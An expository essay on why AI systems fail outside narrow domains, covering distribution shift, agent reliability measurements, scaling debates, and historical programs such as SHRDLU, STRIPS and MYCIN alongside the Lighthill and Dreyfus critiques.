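# Brittleness of AI systems outside narrow domains: causes, examples and whether it is fundamental

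## What brittleness means and when it would count as fundamental

Brittleness is the tendency of a program that performs well on its intended tasks to fail on cases only slightly beyond them, usually without any sign that those cases are outside what it was built for. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) defined it as two faults in expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' knowledge of one field through hand-written rules. They were "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers", and they usually did not detect when they had reached their limits. McCarthy attributed both faults to a lack of common sense knowledge, meaning what nearly everyone knows about objects, people, time and causes, and so rarely writes down.

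A program may be unable to handle a case but still detect that it can't. MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics, returned "unrecognized response" when a doctor entered a bacterium outside its rules, which was unhelpful but safe. For a patient with cholera, however, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy pointed out that the patient would most likely die long before the course ended.

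The unrecognised bacterium is a case of narrowness, and narrowness alone is seldom dangerous. A chess program cannot drive a car, but nobody expects it to, and it cannot take a road as input. Its narrow domain, the restricted set of tasks and situations its builders had in mind, has obvious limits. A program is brittle when it accepts a case it cannot handle and returns an answer that looks like all its other answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are more exposed to this problem than chess programs because they accept any text. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of uneven AI performance, calls the imperfections of such systems "local" and "opaque". A tool can be very good on average and still be hard to use if its user cannot tell where it will fail.

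### Four failures that share the name

People use "brittle" for at least four different failures, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

A chatbot asked to summarize a novel that doesn't exist may produce a summary as confident as its summaries of real books, an example given in *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the oddities of language models. This is a silent error outside the domain, and the closest of the four to McCarthy's complaint. Ordinary monitoring misses it because, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) observes, a model keeps responding when it meets unfamiliar data, so a check on whether the service is running finds nothing wrong. The operator has to monitor the inputs and how well the model's confidence matches its results.

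Other errors occur when a problem inside the domain changes in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. In a school arithmetic problem reprinted by The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Several models did much worse on problems with such remarks added. The arithmetic is no harder, but a model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185.

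Rewording can have the same effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, or programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Most coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some lost accuracy when an instruction was worded differently but meant the same thing, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

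An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make a system err. The textbook Deep Learning with Python describes a well-known demonstration in which a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after each pixel is changed slightly, in the direction computed to raise the network's score for "gibbon". Such an input would almost never arise by chance. The attack therefore proves that an input the system gets wrong exists close to one it gets right, but it is little evidence of how often the system will err in ordinary use. The existence of such inputs matters much more for a security camera than for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

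Finally, a system may give different answers to the same question. For example, an airline's AI agent might grant the same refund request on four attempts out of five. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed; four successes out of five give 0.36. Scores were low across all the models, even though the researchers had set the models' deliberate randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it. This inconsistency is not brittleness in McCarthy's sense, because the input hasn't changed. But it makes brittleness harder to test, because a model that fails a reworded question may have failed by chance. Researchers can only tell whether the rewording mattered by also running the original wording repeatedly.

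The same experiments bear on the second half of McCarthy's definition. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A system that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. They found that discrimination had generally improved on a customer-service benchmark, but on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks involving web searches and files, it had barely changed, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

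### Distribution shift and the robustness gap

For a system that learns from examples, "slightly beyond" has a statistical meaning. The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which the examples come. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the system meets in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the condition as

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

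where x is an input, y is the correct answer to it, and P(x, y) is the probability of meeting the two together. That probability is the product of P(x), how common the input is, and P(y | x), how likely the answer is given the input, and either factor can change. A camera system that learned from daytime roads and now works at night faces a change in the inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. A spam filter faces concept shift when fraudsters start copying the wording of genuine delivery notices: the words are the same as before, and the right answer is different. Concept shift is harder to notice because everything looks familiar.

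Shift does not always cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the damage depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes, and that no general rule links larger shifts to larger risks. The robustness gap, the fall in performance between familiar and shifted test cases, measures the damage directly. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of familiar pictures correctly and 60% of shifted ones. The gap is 35 percentage points, and the error rate rises eightfold, from 5% to 40%. If one picture in ten in daily use is shifted, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%, which hides the weakness on shifted pictures. A small gap does not show that a classifier is good, since a cruder one that scores 58% on both sets has no gap but is less accurate on each.

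The comparison is fair only if the shifted cases are correctly labelled and no harder than the original ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore used photographs whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. It also cited an experiment in which people scored about the same on ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, and on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to replicate it. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. However, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of that drop to pictures with several correct labels, where a model can be marked wrong for naming a different object from the one in the answer key.

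Wrong labels distort measured accuracy most when researchers deliberately select hard cases. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 72% accuracy on a pool of ImageNetV2 images, but only 23% on the images that a screen for model failures had selected from it. They averaged 45% on the selected images whose labels proved correct, so wrong labels accounted for a good share of the apparent drop.

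Calling an AI system "robust" means little unless one specifies the disturbances it can withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites an international standard that describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no system could meet, and contrasts this with the narrower definitions researchers use. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, distinguishes robustness from generalisation. It defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data, and robustness as producing the same output for a given input under a specified set of disturbances.

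### Three things "fundamental" can mean

People who call brittleness fundamental and people who deny it are often answering different questions. On the mildest view, brittleness is an incremental limit, which more rules, data or computing would remove, so it is not fundamental at all. Evidence for this view would be a robustness gap that shrinks steadily as systems grow, measured on cases that differ from the training data in ways nobody foresaw. The cases must be unforeseen because developers can always add known failures to the training data. If a system then handles those cases, the number of other failures remaining is as uncertain as before.

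Some findings refute the simplest version of this view, that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) fixes every problem, but they leave open whether it fixes most problems. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects reports of larger models doing worse on certain benchmarks, and of accuracy falling as a model spends more steps on reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, but that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

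A limit of a method, by contrast, remains until researchers use a different kind of system or idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to have meant this kind of limit in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", called this "a very fundamental thing", and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does very well after 100 hours. He expected research to find a remedy, so he did not use "fundamental" to mean permanent.

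*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "fundamental" in much the same way, for failures that are intrinsic to the architecture of language models and appear across many tasks. It puts inconsistent performance across minor variations in a separate category, "robustness issues", but finds that many failures belong in both.

To show that a method has a limit, researchers would want to find a performance gap that stays the same size as scale increases, an explanation of why it does, and ideally a different design that closes it with similar resources. Coveney and Succi (2025) offer such an explanation in *The wall confronting large language models*. They argue that scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size, data and computing and its performance, severely limit how far language models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. According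 to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, sceptics disagree about the cause, with some blaming the structure of the models and others the way developers train them.

It is also unclear what counts as the same method. Developers have already shifted effort from predicting text to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on grades for its attempts at tasks. Sutskever told Patel that once someone finds a whole new way of training, it becomes ambiguous whether to call it scaling. If such a change fixes brittleness, advocates of scale and of new ideas can both claim to have been right, unless they said beforehand what would count as new.

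In the strongest sense, brittleness is fundamental if no possible system, people included, can escape it. Only a proof could establish that, since a survey of existing systems leaves out the ones nobody has built. One proof of this general kind, in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), shows that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can break a strict standard of competence for any system that fails at least one of them. Every living person fails at least one task, so the result cannot explain why machines would do worse than people. A single counterexample is also enough to rule out a universal limit as the cause of a particular failure. People's scores held steady on ImageNetV2, so no such limit caused the classifiers' losses there.

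### How people fail outside their expertise

Human expertise can also be brittle. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, an intermediate ("Class A") player and a beginner five seconds to look at a chessboard, then asked each to rebuild the position from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

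Their explanation was that the master's short-term memory is no larger than anyone else's, but he recognises familiar groups of four or five pieces and stores each group, or "chunk", as a single item. A random board contains few familiar groups. In a follow-up, he recognised four of nine new positions but rebuilt those barely more accurately than the rest (83% against 79%), which suggests he was not simply recalling whole games.

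The 1973 study tested only one master, which is weak support for a general claim, and later work qualified its finding. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compared 13 experiments with random boards. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in every experiment except the 1973 study. But the advantage was much smaller on random boards, at roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on positions from games.

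A large drop in performance on unfamiliar material is therefore not unique to machines. Years of play and study give the master something like a training distribution, and a random board lies outside it. The master seems to do better on the other half of McCarthy's definition. He said in an interview afterwards that positions that looked "unreasonable" had troubled him. In one experiment reported by Gobet and Simon, masters who saw random boards for five seconds put only about one piece in the wrong place, against about three for weaker players, and mostly left gaps where their memory failed. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it does not show that skill brings caution, and remembering a board is a different task from choosing a move.

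*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the human advantage lies in how people respond to failure. A student who gets a D on a midterm can work harder for the next exam. In the paper's chess example, the coding agent Claude Code kept using the same failing strategy and proposing invalid endgame positions, even though it had already loaded software that could have checked them. This is one case from early 2026, and newer models may well behave differently, but an accuracy score would not distinguish this failure from any other.

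Sutskever told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction as much data as a model is trained on and knows far less, yet does not make the mistakes that models make. If so, people generalise better from less data, which would point to a limit of the way models are trained. But the fifteen-year-old did not start from nothing, and Sutskever allowed that evolution may have supplied part of the advantage. Much of the disagreement over scale is about how much of that inherited advantage more data could replace.

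## Programs for the blocks world, 1968 to 1975

The blocks world consists of a table, coloured blocks and pyramids, sometimes a box, and a hand that moves one object at a time. It is the best-known example of a microworld, a small artificial setting whose builders specify every object and action in advance. Around 1970 it was one of the main testing grounds at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ran. They were already concerned about brittleness, and wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) that they wanted systems that need not be "rebuilt whenever the problems they have to solve are changed slightly".

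### Why Minsky and Papert chose microworlds

Minsky and Papert compared microworlds to the simplified models that engineers use. An engineer who wants to know how a structure vibrates may begin by assuming perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations then give the absurd result that the structure offers infinite resistance at one frequency. This result is still useful because it shows roughly where the real structure has a resonance. A second model, with damping added, gives a finite answer near that frequency. The first model leads to the second even though almost everything in it is false of the real structure. Minsky and Papert thought that everyday thinking depends on many models of this kind, and they planned to build a collection of them.

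Minsky and Papert also thought that AI needed knowledge more than computing power. Programs that proved theorems by general rules of logic worked passably on a small, carefully chosen set of facts. When researchers relaxed these restrictions, the programs ground to what the proposal called "an exponential stop". They suspected that clever people do well largely because their knowledge is well organised, and they steered their students away from improving the general methods.

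Minsky and Papert illustrated the missing knowledge with a children's story. Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good, and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that accepts her remark as true, or merely records that she thinks the ball is poor, would miss that she is bargaining. It needs a "micro-theory" of bargaining, which draws on facts about owning, wanting, persuading and how children compare sweets with toys. Minsky and Papert insisted that the list of such facts was large but not endless, though it seemed endless at first. They guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence to the real world, and that compiling them, like compiling an encyclopedia, would take many years.

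This amounts to a forecast that brittleness could be overcome incrementally, provided researchers first found the right basic concepts for stating the micro-theories. The blocks world was one place to look for those concepts. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, judged it and children's stories better suited to their studies than the puzzles and games of earlier AI research.

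### One command through SHRDLU

The most admired product of this strategy was SHRDLU, a program that discussed blocks in typed English and moved them on request. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT between 1968 and 1970 for his doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970). In Vendelø (2002), *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*, he said that Minsky had suggested children's stories but he wanted something more concrete. Others in the laboratory were building robots that moved blocks, so blocks were a natural choice. SHRDLU drew a simulated hand and table on a screen and had no camera or mechanical arm.

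In a sample session in Winograd (1973), *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, the user asks SHRDLU to stack up the two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The program has to parse the sentence, find the objects, plan the moves and remember enough to answer questions about them afterwards.

SHRDLU's grammar consisted of small programs, each of which looked for one kind of phrase. As soon as the parser had assembled a plausible phrase, other routines checked whether it made sense in the current scene, and the parser could revise its reading if it did not. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the parser first took "the blue pyramid on the block" to be one object. The scene contained no such object, so SHRDLU went back and read "on the block in the box" as the destination. SHRDLU could also treat a request phrased as a question as a command.

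SHRDLU turned the description of an object into a search. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", it searched its records for a red block with equal dimensions, and then for a pyramid resting on that block. When a condition failed, the program returned to its last choice and tried another candidate. For the stacking request, it found the two red blocks and chose the green cube that had nothing on top.

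SHRDLU planned using procedures that called other procedures. To clear the top of a block, for example, it checked for anything resting there, removed whatever it found and checked again. It put the large red block on the table and the green cube on top of that. Before adding the small red cube, it removed a green pyramid that was standing on that cube.

While it worked, SHRDLU recorded which goal each action served. The user later asked why it had picked up the pyramid, and then kept asking why. Each answer went one goal higher: to get rid of the pyramid, to clear off the red cube, to put that cube on the green one, to build the stack. The last answer was that the user had asked for the stack. SHRDLU answered "how" questions by going down the same record and listing the steps.

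Winograd's program took 10 to 15 seconds a sentence, on average, to do all this. It depended on several assumptions that are true of very few places outside a microworld.

SHRDLU had a complete list of the objects, with the shape, colour, size and position of each. When the user said that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, SHRDLU replied that there were only four and named them. A program with an incomplete list couldn't safely contradict the user, or even count the blocks outside the box.

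Winograd left ownership out of SHRDLU's initial facts, and the program accepted whatever the user typed about it. The user said he owned all the blocks that weren't red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU then concluded that he didn't own the box, because there was a pyramid in it and the program's definition of support included a box holding something inside it. The deduction is valid, but few listeners would have made it.

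The vocabulary was fixed too, except for words that the user defined from existing ones. SHRDLU rejected "steeple" as an unknown word, but could build one after the user defined it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. Finally, every action had a known effect. The simulated hand never slipped, and nothing moved unless SHRDLU moved it, so its records were always correct.

SHRDLU was quite good at detecting some of its limits. It reported unknown words, and it asked which pyramid the user meant when there were three. These checks caught gaps in its records and dictionary, but they couldn't reveal that its definition of a familiar word, such as "own", covered much less than the user meant by it.

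When Minsky and Papert printed a version of the dialogue in their 1970 proposal, they warned that it showed the program's strengths "in a particular situation" and used most of the program's vocabulary. The program would have done worse if the user had changed the subject. It could not even discuss how the faces of a block relate to its edges.

### STRIPS and the growth of the search

SHRDLU's knowledge of what an action does was spread through its procedures. In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planning program that put this kind of knowledge into a standard form that many later planners adopted. STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed large blocks around a few bare rooms.

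STRIPS describes a situation as a set of facts. It describes an action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold beforehand), the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. Suppose that block A is on block B, and the robot can move A to the table:

- Preconditions: A is on B; nothing is on A.
- Delete: A is on B.
- Add: A is on the table; nothing is on B.

If S is the set of facts before the action, the set afterwards is

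S′ = (S − Delete) ∪ Add

STRIPS plans by comparing the goal with the current facts and looking for an action that would add a missing fact. Any preconditions of that action that don't yet hold become new goals.

Any fact that the action doesn't mention stays as it was. This convention spares the programmer from having to state that moving A leaves the colour of C unchanged, a requirement that is part of what researchers call the frame problem. But the convention produces errors when the lists leave out a change. Suppose an action for moving a tray lists only the change in the tray's position. If there is a cup on the tray, the program will still record the cup in its old place and will plan to fetch it from there, without signalling an error.

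Complete lists did not guarantee good plans either. Gerald Sussman, another MIT researcher, studied a puzzle in which block C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that pursues the two goals one after the other has to undo its own work. If it moves C aside and puts A on B, it must take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A is underneath both blocks, and it must take them off to move A. The short solution is to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B. By 1975 researchers had planners that could interleave the steps for different goals, so this fault was a limit of the earlier planning method.

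Larger problems are harder because the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly. If all that matters is which block rests on which, three labelled blocks can stand on a table in 13 ways. Six of these are towers of three, six are a tower of two beside a single block, and in one all three blocks stand separately. Five blocks can stand in 501 ways and ten in 58,941,091. For n blocks the number is

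N(n) = Σ (n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), summed over k = 1 to n

where k is the number of towers. One can line up the blocks in n! orders and cut the line into k towers at any k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. Dividing by k! removes the duplicates, since it makes no difference which tower comes first. Going from five blocks to ten multiplies the number of arrangements by almost 118,000.

This growth, called the combinatorial explosion, would make a program that examined arrangements blindly far too slow. A child who knows how blocks behave can ignore nearly all the arrangements. She can take every block down to the table and then build what she wants from the bottom up. This moves each block at most twice, so ten blocks never need more than 20 moves. But Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest possible plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large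 case.

General theorem provers had no such knowledge of their subject to guide them. Winograd (1974) said in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that doubling the number of facts squared a prover's running time. By that rule, a prover that takes 100 steps with ten facts takes 10,000 with twenty and 100 million with forty. He reported that these provers usually handled fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten.

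### Beyond the tabletop

A program that views a real desk through a camera receives a grid of brightness values rather than a list of objects. It has to work out what is on the desk before it can handle the greater number of objects there than in a blocks world.

The MIT vision programs of 1970 sharpened the contrasts in an image, found edges, grouped the edges into bodies and then identified the bodies. Minsky and Papert hoped to analyse a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, but admitted that their programs worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows or reflections. A line in the image could be the edge of a block or a reflection in a shiny surface. One program, SEE, separated overlapping blocks very well but often failed on a wall of repeated blocks, where neighbouring bodies share too many edges.

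Errors also accumulated from one stage to the next. If each of five stages were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59% of the time. To address this, the MIT group let later stages send queries back to earlier ones. For example, if an edge-finder missed a line, a later check for complete shapes would identify where to search again. This made the programs more reliable for the same amount of computing, but someone still had to work out how shadows, textures and reflections behave. Minsky and Papert wrote that they scarcely understood textures.

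The roboticist Rodney Brooks later called the simulated blocks world bogus because it leaves out whatever would be difficult about arranging blocks in a real warehouse (Woolridge, 2021, *Hitting the Books*). Besides shadows, a real robot has to deal with objects it drops, people who move things while it is planning, and objects hidden from its camera behind a box.

Another difficulty was that understanding a remark in conversation can depend on everyday knowledge and the speaker's purpose. Winograd gave the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" refers to the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but to the bottle if he has just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, the listener has to know that nobody repairs a Coke bottle, that a broken bottle spills its contents and that a spill can spoil a table. He also has to assume that the speaker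 mentioned the accident to explain his request. SHRDLU could check whether a user already had the answer to his own question, but Winograd wrote that its rules covered only "the tiniest bit" of the knowledge involved.

Accounts of SHRDLU's reliability differ. *SHRDLU resurrection (2002)*, a website that collects recollections of the program and attempts to revive it, quotes one computer scientist who saw it crash "a lot" at MIT. Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student there, recalled that the original ran smoothly and that a version he helped rewrite around 1972 was "utterly robust". By 1974 Vaughan Pratt could not get a sensible response from it, because changes to the laboratory's operating system had gradually broken it. This is a kind of fragility, but such changes can break a program whether or not it understands anything beyond blocks, so these accounts are poor evidence about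 the limits of microworlds.

The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* included sections on vision outside the blocks world and on more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU. But Winograd came to think that the approach would not extend. He said in 2004, in answers published in *SHRDLU resurrection*, that the limitations he met when he tried to take SHRDLU beyond microworlds had opened the way to his later, more critical philosophy. He saw "fundamental gulfs" between programs like SHRDLU and whatever happens in human brains.

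He had strong reason to hope the program would work beyond the blocks world, so his verdict carries weight. But he was looking back after more than thirty years, and his answers don't describe what he tried or how each attempt failed, so they can't show whether a larger team or better basic concepts would have got further.

### The Lighthill report and the replies

The best-known attack on AI in these years came from James Lighthill, a distinguished expert on fluid dynamics who had not worked in the field. The Science Research Council, the main funder of research in British universities, had asked him for a survey of AI. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion.

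Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of work on general-purpose robots. He had hopes for the first two but found the third mostly disappointing, and he gave the combinatorial explosion as the main technical reason. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows far faster, so a general method that works on a small store will fail on a large one. Programs that avoided this failure did so because people had given them detailed knowledge of one particular problem, which was of little use for the next. Lighthill therefore saw little prospect of a general program that could cope with a large subject.

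The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and the contributors disagreed considerably. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended the middle category as basic research in its own right. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI was valuable chiefly for what it could contribute to theories of the human mind. Donald Michie, whose group in Edinburgh had built a robot that assembled wooden toys, defended the field most directly. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was closer to Lighthill's view and would have been happy to drop the name "artificial intelligence".

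McCarthy, at Stanford, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many researchers but cited no specific papers. He also objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what McCarthy considered the main work of the field, the study of how problems and information are structured, regardless of whether a person or a machine solves the problems.

AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion. Minsky and Papert had described it three years earlier but, unlike Lighthill, concluded that programs needed more knowledge and less blind search. The blocks world gives them some support, since one simple rule about taking towers down makes 58,941,091 arrangements manageable. Lighthill could answer that a person had to think of the rule, and that it is useless for bargaining over a ball. Both points are right, but they don't settle how easily a program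 could get the knowledge it needs for each new subject, and in 1973 there was little evidence about that.

The combinatorial explosion accounts well for the failures of the theorem provers, which ran out of time, but not for every failure of the period. SHRDLU failed when the conversation turned to the faces and edges of blocks because it had no concepts for discussing them. A much faster computer would not have fixed this, and would have helped the theorem provers only somewhat. By Winograd's rule, if a system needed 100 steps to handle ten facts, a million-fold increase in speed would only let it handle forty in the same time.

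Lighthill's argument can't establish a limit on every system either. People know far more than a hundred facts, yet they recall a few relevant ones without trying all the combinations. So there must be some way to avoid the combinatorial explosion, at least for the problems people solve.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, had a more radical objection. He accepted that SHRDLU did well on its tabletop, but in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do* he denied that such a tabletop was a small piece of the everyday world.

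People speak of smaller worlds within the everyday one, such as the worlds of business and the theatre. Dreyfus pointed out that nobody can understand business without already understanding much of ordinary life, including what it is to want something, make a promise or be cheated. These smaller worlds build on a shared background and make sense only to someone who has it. A microworld is a self-contained set of facts without that background, so joining a thousand microworlds together would produce a longer list of facts without supplying the background.

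Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, remarked that SHRDLU's only test of whether someone owned a block was whether its records listed that person as the owner. The program had no information about what owners can do, such as sell a thing, lend it or object when somebody takes it. A programmer could add rules for selling and lending, but those would refer to money, trust and time, and each of these would need rules of its own.

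Minsky and Papert had foreseen that the list would be long, and their engineering example is the natural reply to Dreyfus. Engineers start with a false, simplified model and correct it, and AI researchers could do the same. This reply depends on whether common sense can be added the way friction can. An engineer knows which terms the first model left out, and can add damping without changing what "mass" means. Dreyfus thought that nothing comparable was possible for everyday life, because what counts as relevant depends on the whole situation. Minsky and Papert conceded part of this when they wrote that it was "a nontrivial problem" to know when the bargaining model applies to a story. A program with a million correct statements would still have to decide which of them mattered for understanding what Janet said.

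Dreyfus also criticised researchers for what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as part of the distance to the final goal. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's version, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to be making progress towards the moon. An early success is an improvement, but it gives no reason to expect that more of the same work will reach the goal.

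Machine translation was an earlier example. Early researchers thought that a program could translate by looking up each word in a dictionary and rearranging the results by the rules of grammar. This worked for some sentences. But Winograd pointed out in his lectures that "the fish was bought by the cook" and "the fish was bought by the river" have the same form, and that only someone who knows that rivers don't buy fish can translate both. By his account, a 1964 report from the National Academy of Sciences concluded that machine translation would not succeed with the existing techniques.

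That conclusion was right about the techniques, but it would have been wrong about translation in general. Programs that learned from large collections of translated text later did the job well enough for hundreds of millions of people, without anyone writing down everyday facts such as that rivers can't buy things. The first-step fallacy is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but it doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. If the next attempt uses a different method, an early failure is as weak a guide to the result as an early success.

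Dreyfus had an independent reason for expecting failure, which was his account of the everyday background. That reason applies most strongly to programs whose builders try to write the background down as facts and rules. SHRDLU was such a program, and its history fits his prediction, but it also fits other explanations. The blocks-world researchers entered only a tiny part of the million statements that Minsky and Papert had asked for, so they never properly tested the estimate. This form of the argument would not apply to a system that acquired its background from experience or examples, though such a system might still go wrong for other reasons, as language models do on some blocks-world puzzles.

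Winograd said his conversations with Dreyfus had helped turn him away from AI, but he told Vendelø in 2000 that he saw no ultimate limit on machine intelligence. He considered the brain a mechanical system and thought the obstacle was a lack of basic science, which he expected to come from biology. In the meantime, he predicted more successes like speech dictation. When he was a student, people had argued heatedly over whether a computer could recognise speech without fully understanding it, and nobody in the laboratory where he wrote SHRDLU had studied statistics. Programs had since reached accuracies of up to 90% using statistics and a great deal of computing power.

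## Expert systems in use, 1972 to 1995

Minsky and Papert had wanted to give a machine most of what an ordinary person knows, which they guessed might take up to a million statements. The builders of expert systems instead chose a single speciality in which a few people far outperformed everyone else, questioned one of those people for months, and wrote down the answers as rules. This could give a program much of the relevant knowledge of one small subject, so it was a reasonable test of the idea that programs lacked knowledge more than computing power.

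### How MYCIN used its rules

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues began at Stanford in 1972, advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and later on meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these patients before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN worked out which organisms were likely and chose drugs to cover them. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, counted 450 rules in the program, plus 500 to 1,000 facts, such as penicillin being the usual drug for streptococcal infections.

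Lecture slides from MIT reproduce Rule 27, which concerns a type of bacterium called Bacteroides:

- If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test),
- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen),
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is Bacteroides.

MYCIN worked backwards from conclusions to evidence, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collects every rule with a conclusion about identity and tries them in turn. Rule 27 requires a negative gram stain, so finding the stain's result becomes the new goal. MYCIN first checks the patient's record. If the result isn't there, it looks for other rules that would establish it and works through their conditions in the same way. If no rule helps, it prompts the doctor for the result. UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* lists this as the last step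 in its outline of the procedure. If the doctor enters "negative", MYCIN goes on to the organism's shape. If the doctor enters "positive", it drops Rule 27 and tries the next rule.

The number 0.7 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. It is not a probability. Since few rules were conclusive, MYCIN tried all those that bore on a goal and combined their support. Two rules in favour of the same conclusion, with certainty factors a and b, gave

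c = a + b(1 − a)

If a second rule supported Bacteroides with a factor of 0.4, the total would be 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. Each rule raised the total by a fraction of what remained between it and 1 (certainty), and the order of the rules did not affect the result.

This design avoided two of the difficulties that had troubled earlier programs. The doctor typed only single words or standard phrases, so MYCIN never had to interpret ordinary English. It also had little trouble with the combinatorial explosion. The program had a list of 120 organisms (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984, *Major Lessons from This Work*). There are more than 3.6 billion ways to choose six organisms from such a list, but MYCIN never had to compare these combinations because it considered each organism separately and kept those with enough evidence. Lighthill had complained that programs escaped the explosion only when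 people gave them detailed knowledge of one problem, and MYCIN's builders had given it that kind of knowledge.

MYCIN also worked quite well when some evidence was missing. Several rules usually pointed to the same organism, so one missing fact seldom changed the result. Buchanan reported that when too many facts were missing, the program notified the doctor that it could not reach a reliable conclusion.

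### The evaluation of 1979

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. They also compared the treatment each patient had actually received.

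Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
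|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious diseases fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
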